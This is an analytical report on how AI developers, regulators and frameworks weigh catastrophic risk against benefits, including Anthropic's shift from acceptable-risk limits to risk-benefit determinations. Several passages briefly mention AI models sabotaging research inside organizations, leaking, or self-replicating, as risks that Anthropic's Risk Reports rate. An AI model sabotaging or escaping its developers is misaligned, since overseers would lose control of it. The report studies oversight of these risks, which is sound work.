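A stronger reply is that stopping AI would bind everyone too. A dying person willing to take a 50% risk can't launch superintelligence for themselves alone, so a ban denies them their only chance of a cure. Bostrom adds that if policy gives priority to the worst off, as many people think it should, it ought to give extra weight to the wishes of the old and sick.

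This reply shows that no policy can satisfy everyone, but it doesn't make the two impositions equal. Doctors can't perform a dangerous experiment on an unwilling person, even if the results might save someone who will otherwise die. If the same principle applies to superintelligence, those who want the gamble need the agreement of those who don't, or at least a decision by governments that represent both. Häggström was 58 when he responded to Bostrom's paper, so he probably stood to gain more than the average person from the gamble, but he called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

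Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized Bostrom's argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*. That doesn't show that Anthropic or any other AI company uses the argument to make decisions.

### Hendrycks on utilitarian reasoning at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, worries about a different kind of benefit weighting. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he argues that total utilitarianism could lead AI developers to risk human extinction. Total utilitarians want to maximize total wellbeing (pleasure minus suffering), and they give equal weight to equal wellbeing in any creature that can feel.

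Hendrycks argues that if AIs could feel, they might become what philosophers call "utility monsters", beings that get far more pleasure from any resource than people do. Total wellbeing would then be highest if AIs received all resources. He cites an earlier paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that describes a compromise in which AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. Hendrycks doubts that anyone could control the outcome so precisely. He imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge, but utilitarians release the AIs anyway because they believe AIs would create more wellbeing, even though humanity might not survive.

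This reasoning takes in the wellbeing of many more beings than Bostrom's 2026 paper does. Bostrom leaves out the wellbeing of AIs, so human extinction destroys everything of value in his model. On the view Hendrycks attacks, happy AIs could make up for the people who died. The loss *L* in the break-even formula would then shrink towards zero, and the tolerated risk would approach 100%. A very large expected benefit can outweigh a high chance of human extinction whether someone counts only existing people or every being that might ever feel.

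Readers debated the essay on an effective altruism forum, in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members are sympathetic to utilitarianism. One reader complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, and noted that slave owners would have disliked them too. Utilitarians might want humans to survive and stay in control if they doubt that AIs can feel, or fear that AIs would suffer.

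Another reader pointed out that a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals, which probably wouldn't include anyone's wellbeing. This gives utilitarians a strong reason to oppose an uncontrolled launch, but it doesn't fully answer Hendrycks, because his example concerns people who have convinced themselves that the AIs have good values.

Hendrycks has less support for his claims about what AI company staff believe. He writes that a large fraction of people in AI development hold or lean towards utilitarian views, but he cites no survey. His main figures are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. Critch thinks that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI would be morally superior, and that another 5% would accept it because they believe AI would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists marriages, a shared house and past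 roles that connect senior staff, especially at Anthropic, to effective altruism, but these ties don't show how much extinction risk anyone would accept.

Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Many staff are plainly worried about the danger, and Fortune reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 as concern grew. But someone can fear extinction and still accept some risk of it for a large enough benefit, so the letter doesn't refute his argument. A company that used a benefit-weighted limit would have to decide whose wellbeing counted as a benefit. Unless it published that decision, outsiders couldn't tell whether the future happiness of AIs had helped to justify a risk to people's lives.

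## Anthropic's policy: from acceptable risk levels to a risk-benefit determination

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a dangerous model unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. It now promises to explain every few months whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Both promises come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk that it first published in September 2023 and had revised eight times by July 2026.

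### Acceptable risk without a number

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version based on acceptable risk levels. Anthropic repeated its commitment to use safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", but gave no number for an acceptable level. Instead, it relied on capability thresholds and paired each one with the safeguards it thought would make the risk acceptable.

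One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model with that ability needed stronger protections against misuse and theft, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). If Anthropic couldn't show that a new model was well below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic had also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

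These requirements did not depend on how useful a particular model was. But Anthropic wrote that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" when it drew them up. It had set no threshold for cyberattacks, and thought it might not need stricter safeguards there if the same abilities turned out to help defenders. Koessler and colleagues likewise think developers should consider benefits when setting a fixed limit but not when applying it.

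The limit was less fixed than the Delaney clause, however, because Anthropic could change it without outside approval. In October 2024 it decided that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would not need ASL-3 protections, at least at the level of ability Anthropic had originally considered. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic justified both changes by arguing that the danger was smaller than the old rules implied, not by appealing to benefits.

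### Benefits that exceed costs

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* in February 2026. In the introduction, Anthropic says it aims to ensure that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified, and why.

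Taken literally, this is the break-even rule with no margin of safety. Anthropic doesn't require the benefits to be several times larger than the risks, and it doesn't set a level of risk that no benefit could justify. Later versions keep the same aim, up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

Anthropic still recommends the stricter kind of standard to the whole industry. For instance, if a model could help people with basic training make a biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The model's benefits play no part in that argument. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself, but says it can't commit to following all its recommendations alone. In effect, it recommends something close to a fixed limit for everyone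 but applies a benefit-weighted limit to itself until others agree.

| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Keep risks below acceptable levels | Make benefits exceed costs |
| How Anthropic applies the limit | Capability thresholds with required safeguards | An overall judgment in each Risk Report |
| When benefits count | When Anthropic writes the thresholds and safeguards | In every Risk Report |
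| Effect of competitors' behavior | None on the required safeguards | Can help to justify going ahead |

### The collective action problem

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company can't control the total risk from AI. If Anthropic paused to add safeguards while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might end up less safe. The company said this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

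Suppose five companies have similar models, which together create a 10% chance of catastrophe. If one company withdraws its model, terrorists can still use the other four, so the chance falls only to 9.5%. The company has given up its income and influence to reduce the risk by half a percentage point. If it could have used that influence to persuade the others to adopt better safeguards, withdrawing might have made things worse. A fixed ceiling on the company's absolute risk would force it to withdraw anyway.

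But all five companies can reason this way, as Koessler and colleagues warned. Each finds that its marginal risk is only 0.5%, which a fairly modest benefit could justify, while the world still faces a 10% risk that none of them would defend. Anthropic says the problem needs a collective solution. It wants outside bodies to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough, and it says it will campaign for this.

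A company's choices also affect its competitors, which makes marginal risk hard to measure. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its progress may speed up other developers. They can train models on Claude's answers, work out Anthropic's methods, or raise money more easily because Anthropic has shown that AI is profitable. If Anthropic subtracts the risk it attributes to other companies, it therefore leaves out some risk that would not exist without Anthropic.

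Anthropic wasn't sure whether faster progress makes the world more or less safe overall, because faster progress leaves less time for research and regulation but might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. Anthropic called its own effect on other developers a meaningful caveat to its conclusions about low risk, and did not try to estimate the size of that effect.

### Conditions for using marginal risk

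Anthropic must disclose more if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it wants to continue partly because its own contribution is small. The Risk Report must then:

- compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- set out any benefits of keeping its existing models or building stronger ones;
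- describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

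This requirement doesn't apply when Anthropic justifies a risk by a model's benefits alone. Suppose Anthropic concluded that a new model carried a 2% risk of catastrophe that no competitor's model would otherwise create, but that the expected medical advances were worth it. The policy wouldn't require the board or the Trust to vote, although this would be a purer case of benefit weighting than any argument about competitors. The board could still intervene, and would probably want to, but the policy leaves the decision to two company employees.

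### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic firmly promises to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which in the February version meant one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make such an argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

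Neither promise covers the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, a close race against at least one careless competitor. The first promise also lapses if Anthropic decides it no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic would then no longer have to wait, even though its model would be just as dangerous as before the rival caught up, and no more beneficial.

To keep these promises, Anthropic also has to know what competitors have built, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Companies can keep their best models private, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. Anthropic has said since April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 it says that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

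### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 of the policy, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. In the report, Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk in words.

| Danger | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside important organizations | Very low but not negligible |
| AI models that automate research and development | Very low |
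| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic discusses both marginal and absolute risk in the report, but it defines absolute risk unusually, as the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. Neither measure covers the industry's actual risk, because marginal risk excludes the danger from less careful companies and absolute risk is defined as if no such companies existed.

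In the section on benefits, Anthropic considers only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry. This leaves out most of the cures and economic growth that people usually have in mind when they argue that AI is worth its risks, because other companies' models could provide them too. Bostrom's 1,400 extra years of life don't appear at all. Anthropic counts three kinds of benefit:

- **Useful applications.** It puts extra effort into areas such as medicine, science and education. Charities get discounts of 70–75% on some of its products, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its tools for searching scientific literature in the previous 28 days.
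- **Practical safety methods.** It develops ways to make models safer and harder to steal, tries to make these methods cheap enough for a competitive company, and publishes many of them so that others can copy them.
- **Information and advice.** It publishes tests of what its models can do and advises governments on AI, and it believes people take it more seriously because it builds some of the most advanced models.

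The section gives almost no quantities besides the discount and the number of scientists, and neither measures how much good Anthropic has done. It doesn't estimate how many lives the company has saved or how much it has reduced the risk of catastrophe.

The conclusion is a single paragraph. Anthropic says the risks are low, repeats its caveat about speeding up the industry, and judges that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because that work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. This is reasonable if the risks really are low, since even a small benefit can outweigh a tiny expected loss. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument will have to depend more on the benefits if the risks rise, and says it may then discuss the benefits in more detail.

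Two of the three benefits are mainly ways of reducing risk from AI, so this argument differs from Bostrom's. If Anthropic adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe but its safety methods remove a full point by making other companies safer, the total risk falls, and nobody has to decide how much a cure for aging is worth. American nuclear regulators also compare risks when they ask whether a reactor is at least about as safe for society as other ways of making electricity. They could roughly estimate the deaths from coal pollution, but nobody knows how many companies use safer methods because of Anthropic, or how much safer the methods make them.

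The benefits also come from the company as a whole rather than from any particular model. If staying at the frontier does the good, then any model that helps Anthropic stay there can be credited with the same benefit, even if it isn't useful to the public. Anthropic judges its activities as a whole, so it doesn't count the benefit again for each release. But such a determination can't show whether the company should have released a particular model or waited six months to release it with better safeguards.

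The risks and benefits being weighed also cover different periods. Most of the risks come from existing models, while the benefits include influence that Anthropic expects to grow as AI becomes more powerful. The much higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe from Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, don't contradict a rating of "very low", because they mostly concern future systems, including those of other companies. But if Anthropic counts its future influence as a benefit, it should also count the future danger that its present work helps to create. Its caveat about speeding up the industry covers only part of that danger.

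The report's clearest example of benefits affecting a safety decision concerns biological weapons. Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to every request that might help a well-funded team develop a new kind of biological weapon, partly because this could obstruct valuable research in the life sciences. It rated this danger the highest of the four, but it wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. By the time it released Claude Mythos 5 later in the year, it had become much stricter about biology, and one critic called its filters "draconian".

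### The August 2026 Risk Report

The second Risk Report covered the period up to July 15, 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (formerly called sabotage) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary on his blog, gives a slightly different reason. He writes that Anthropic's main argument still pointed to a very low risk, but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. He also reports that Anthropic rated automated research "low", with less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing most of the code Anthropic put into use, and that AI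 had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

The list of benefits got longer, but most of the new entries were of the same kinds as before. From Mowshowitz's summary, they included:

- delaying the wider release of Claude Mythos Preview while selected organizations used it to secure their software;
- refusing to let customers use its models for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons;
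- supporting state laws on AI safety and opposing a federal law that would override them;
- research on the character and welfare of its models.

These are mostly examples of Anthropic behaving responsibly while it builds powerful AI. They are evidence that a less responsible company in its place would do more harm, but they don't show how much more. Anthropic again concluded that the benefits of continuing its work outweigh the risks.

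The higher risk rating therefore did not change the conclusion. That may be right if the risk is still below the break-even point. But Anthropic has never said where it thinks that point is, so outsiders can't tell whether "low" is far below it or close, or whether "moderate" would be too high. It is easier to check whether a risk meets the British nuclear limits, because anyone can compare the estimated risk with a published number.

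Anthropic did give numbers for new biological weapons. In Mowshowitz's account, it estimated a 1–10% chance that any one capable group would try to make a weapon much worse than COVID-19, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody would then use the weapon or release it by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range he reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would be consistent with about ten such groups.

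These figures show how hard a real risk-benefit calculation would be. Anthropic wrote that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that amount is $200 billion, and a new weapon would do ten times as much damage as COVID-19, the expected damage is between $1 billion and $400 billion a year. A company whose models raised the chance of an attack by a tenth would add between $100 million and $40 billion a year. A benefit worth $5 billion a year would far outweigh the low estimate but fall far short of the high one. Mowshowitz thinks even the top of Anthropic's range is too low.

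Anthropic also revealed that it had a stronger model, Model 2, which it didn't plan to release. The public would gain little from Model 2 directly, but the model could still sabotage Anthropic's research or leak, even if only Anthropic used it. Under a benefit-weighted limit, the small direct benefit to the public should lower the tolerated risk. Anthropic could reply that Model 2 helps it stay at the frontier and study safety, but then nearly all of the model's benefits would be those to Anthropic and whatever good the company does with them.

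### Who checks the weighing

Anthropic writes the risk assessment, lists the benefits of its own work and decides whether they outweigh the risks. Mowshowitz was grateful for how much it disclosed, including several embarrassing mistakes, and saw some merit in the benefits it claimed. But he thought Anthropic obviously couldn't be objective about whether its own work passes a cost-benefit test. He also thought that whether it passes depended heavily on how Anthropic would behave in the future, since the purpose of reaching its present position was to use it well later.

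One of the mistakes shows why outsiders might also doubt the risk ratings, since a rating of "very low" assumes that the safeguards are switched on. For almost a year, Anthropic didn't apply its usual filters for biological weapons to 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people working for a contractor, because a label wrongly marked them as internal. Anthropic's main worry, which Mowshowitz shared, was that it might have made similar mistakes it hadn't found.

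METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of the February report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it found that Anthropic based its rating for automated research mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. Claude had become too good at the standard tests for the results to be very informative, so Anthropic asked its staff whether the model could do a junior researcher's job. The employees knew the model well, but the sample was small, and all of them worked for the company whose risk they were judging.

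Anthropic had admitted to a similar weakness before METR's criticism. In February, it wrote on its policy page (2026) that ruling out such abilities was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". In April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The Trust didn't use this power for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time. The August *Risk Report* (2026) did include a review of the misalignment section by Claude. This review raised some useful concerns but is hardly independent.

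An external review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The reviewers must comment on the quality of the reasoning and say where they disagree. They can criticize the risk-benefit determination but can't overrule it.

Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic changes its thresholds too easily. Under the policy's original idea, a company would decide in advance what to do if a model reached a certain level. He now expects Anthropic to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to make them strict, but he wants it to make some real sacrifices before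 doing so.

The threshold for new biological weapons shows how hard such changes can be to judge. In February it covered models that could significantly help a team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May it has covered models that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new version applies to less severe attacks, including those only as bad as COVID-19, but it requires the model to help in a more specific way. Mowshowitz thought the new version reflected a reasonable choice of main danger but worried that Anthropic would overlook others.

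### The November threshold and the pause on releases

Anthropic revised its definition of a highly capable model twice between February and July. The current definition applies if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. It also applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress and automated research is a plausible cause.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements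 can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

It isn't clear what this obliges Anthropic to do. The promises to delay and the automatic requirement for external review both refer to a highly capable model, and Anthropic hasn't said that any of its released models is one. The first promise also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but it applies only if no competitor is close. Still, Anthropic said that it had reached the threshold when it could have waited for clearer evidence.

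On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The policy permits such a pause but doesn't require it, so Anthropic can end it when it chooses. A pause on releases would do more to prevent misuse by the public than sabotage inside the company, since Anthropic can still use unreleased models itself.

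### Amodei's proposal for government power over training

Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would take some of these decisions away from companies. It calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

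Amodei also thinks it is a mistake to ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks as though the risks were fixed, because they depend on how carefully developers and governments act. This is a fair criticism of the break-even formula, which takes the probability of catastrophe as given. A company with a 2% risk and a break-even probability of 9% shouldn't go ahead if it could cheaply reduce the risk to 0.5% first. British nuclear operators have to make such improvements even when their risk is below the limit. But some risk will remain after a company has taken every reasonable precaution, and somebody still has to decide whether it is too high.

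Under Amodei's proposal, a government could make that decision for every developer it regulates. This would solve much of the collective action problem within one country, because a company that stopped would know that its domestic rivals had to meet the same standard. Companies could no longer defend building a dangerous model by saying that a domestic competitor would build it anyway. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Anthropic could afford strict rules more easily than a small new company could, though its policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs.

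The government would also need a test for when to block a training run. It could block any run above a fixed level of risk, or it could weigh benefits against risks as Anthropic does. If it weighed them, it might make the same argument about other countries that Anthropic makes about other companies. An American official could accept that a training run was dangerous and still allow it, on the grounds that stopping would only let China take the lead. Anthropic lists keeping democracies in the lead as one way that faster AI development might reduce risk.

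## Government commitments, the EU code and other companies' frameworks

Governments have mostly told AI companies to set their own limits on catastrophic risk. Some rules bar a company from releasing a model that exceeds its own limit, and California can fine a company for breaking its published policy. But the rules leave companies a lot of freedom to decide whether to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

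### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary promises about AI safety. AGORA archived the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". According to a UK government summary, each also agreed to "not develop or deploy" a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

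As written, this is a fixed limit. The company chooses it in advance, and the clauses on thresholds make no exception for especially useful models. Elsewhere, the commitments allow a company to withhold information from the public if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They contain no similar provision for weighing a model's benefits when deciding whether to release it.

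However, each company picks its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and must explain its choice. A company could choose a loose threshold because it expects enormous benefits from AI and still keep its promise. It can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic could cite this provision to defend its switch to a risk-benefit determination, but a policy that sets no intolerable level of risk is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop at such a level.

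*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues for the research organization SaferAI, found 12 published frameworks. It lists six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had promised a framework but not produced one.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risks", a category meant for the most capable models. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) and following its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

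Signatories to the EU code must write down criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to continue developing a model, sell it or use it. The criteria are normally risk tiers based on what a model can do, which the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already called for. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the acceptable level themselves but must do so beforehand, which stops them from adjusting it just before a release.

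Suppose a company has decided not to release any model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. A week before launch, its staff learn that its new model can do this and is also excellent at designing vaccines. Under the code, the company would have to add safeguards until the risk was acceptable by its original criteria. It couldn't use the vaccine benefits to justify raising the limit, although it could have considered them when it first wrote the criteria, since the code's commitment on acceptable risk doesn't mention benefits. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend.

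The weak point is the period between releases. The code expects companies to update their risk management as models improve, and a company could use an update to loosen its criteria. The regulator, the EU's AI Office, would at least see the change, because signatories send it their frameworks.

The code also requires a safety margin. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that the margin should allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, for improvements after testing and for users who get around the safeguards. If a company's limit were a 1% risk and its estimates could be wrong by a factor of five, it might accept an estimated risk of no more than 0.2%. But the code lets companies rate risks as "moderate" or "critical" instead of using percentages, which makes it much harder to tell whether the margin is wide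 enough.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophe partly as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no maximum probability for such an event. Each company decides which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and the law doesn't prohibit it from considering benefits in that decision.

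SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. The fines give voluntary promises some legal force, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, because a pledge to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a pledge to halt training above a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

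New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the act much closer to SB 53. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, relies mainly on published frameworks and reports of safety incidents.

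Even the RAISE Act's original bar on "unreasonable" risk might not have set a fixed limit. American pesticide law also forbids "unreasonable" risks, and it requires the EPA to consider a product's benefits when judging them. If New York's courts had read the RAISE Act the same way, a developer could have argued that a dangerous model's benefits made its risk reasonable. Unlike under SB 53, though, a court could have rejected that argument.

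| Text | Does it set a limit? | May benefits raise the limit? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company must set one | The clauses on thresholds don't mention benefits | The company, with advice from governments |
| EU code (2025) | Each company must set one before release | Possibly when the company writes its criteria, but not at release | The company, with the AI Office informed |
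| SB 53 (2025) | No, but companies must publish their thresholds | The company can choose | The company |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Yes, "unreasonable risk" | Probably, depending on how courts read "unreasonable" | The company first, then the courts |
| RAISE Act, final version | No, but companies must publish a framework | The company can choose | The company |

### What the other companies promise

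Because the rules leave so much to the companies, the companies' own frameworks matter more than the rules that require them. For each of five frameworks, the table gives the wording that comes closest to a limit and a provision that weakens it. All five are the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed. The last column gives a score from 0% to 100% for how well each company defined the maximum risk it would accept.

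| Company | Closest thing to a limit | Provision that weakens it | Score for stated risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" | Applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" the harm | 22% |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | May judge its safeguards against those of competitors | 16% |
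| xAI | "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" | "may" shut down a system if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | "heightened risk of severe harm" | No acceptance criteria for misalignment | Under 10% |
| Microsoft | Capability levels, with no number for risk | Doesn't specify which misuse safeguards apply at which level | Under 10% |

OpenAI and xAI give numbers for severity but not for probability. xAI's staff can't use its figure of 100 deaths to decide whether to release a model with a one in a million chance of causing that many deaths, or one with a 10% chance. OpenAI's most precise threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and applies when a model helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Outsiders could in principle check whether this has happened, but OpenAI doesn't state how much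 danger it associates with that pace of research.

Meta refers to benefits most openly. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it assesses a model's benefits alongside its risks, and Meta wrote that it hoped to encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits". It has also promised to stop development if it can't reduce a catastrophic risk enough. The framework therefore has elements of capped weighing, but the cap depends on other companies' models, because Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables an attack that another company's model already makes possible.

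xAI's word "unjustifiable" implies that some material risks are justifiable, and a model's benefits are an obvious candidate for the justification. The company has also shown how easily a self-imposed limit can disappear. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped them because of Grok 4, but a company bound by the draft would have had to respond to the results.

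Google's 2018 principle that benefits must "substantially outweigh" risks was an explicit benefit-weighted rule. Google DeepMind's framework instead sets "critical capability levels" that trigger a review of safeguards. For misuse, DeepMind must make a case that a model is safe enough before releasing it to the public. For misalignment, it describes its levels as exploratory and declines to attach "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them. The framework therefore sets no limit on misalignment risk, which is what most worries people who expect AI to cause human extinction.

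Microsoft's framework is the least informative on this question. It links security measures to capability levels, and Microsoft retests models after adding safeguards, but the framework doesn't put a number on the risk that may remain.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On stated risk tolerance, no company reached 25%, the score for addressing a criterion only partially.

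The scores were low because none of the 12 companies combined probability and severity in a single statement of how much risk it would accept, and none documented a process for choosing that level. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside advice or public opinion on it. The typical American or British nuclear plant operator couldn't choose its own limit on risk, so the comparison with nuclear power is, if anything, generous to the AI companies.

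The scores have limitations. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. They graded documents, so a company with good private practices but a short framework would score badly, and they had to judge how much credit to give vague phrases. SaferAI helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third. These problems affect the rankings more than the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

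A company can state how much risk it would accept even though, as companies can fairly point out, nobody yet knows how to estimate these risks well. Stelling and colleagues argue that every company already has a risk tolerance, implied by the safeguards it chooses, and that writing it down would let outsiders dispute it and notice if the company loosened it.

The frameworks also treat each danger separately. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely explain how they would judge a model's total risk. If a company accepted a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from each of four independent dangers, it would accept a total risk of about 0.4%, perhaps without having decided to.

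### Limits that move with competitors

Competitors' behavior, as well as benefits, can loosen a company's limit. OpenAI's framework lets it consider competitors' safeguards when it judges its own. Even before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's framework had a similar clause. Under version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had already created the same danger without equivalent protection.

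Under clauses like these, companies measure marginal risk, but they don't agree on the baseline. They have compared their models with human experts, the world before such models existed, their own previous model and their competitors' products. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without any company noticing.

Suppose every company accepts a new model if it is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. After ten releases, each at the limit, the newest model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline, even though every release passed the test. European transport regulators avoid this drift by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. AI companies could adopt that rule, but it would be hard to satisfy when each new model can do things that no earlier model could.

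### What experts want

In autumn 2024, Jonas Schuett, a co-author of Koessler's paper, and his colleagues surveyed 166 experts from academia, government, companies and civil society about limits of this kind (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean rating |
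|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on other industries' limits | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
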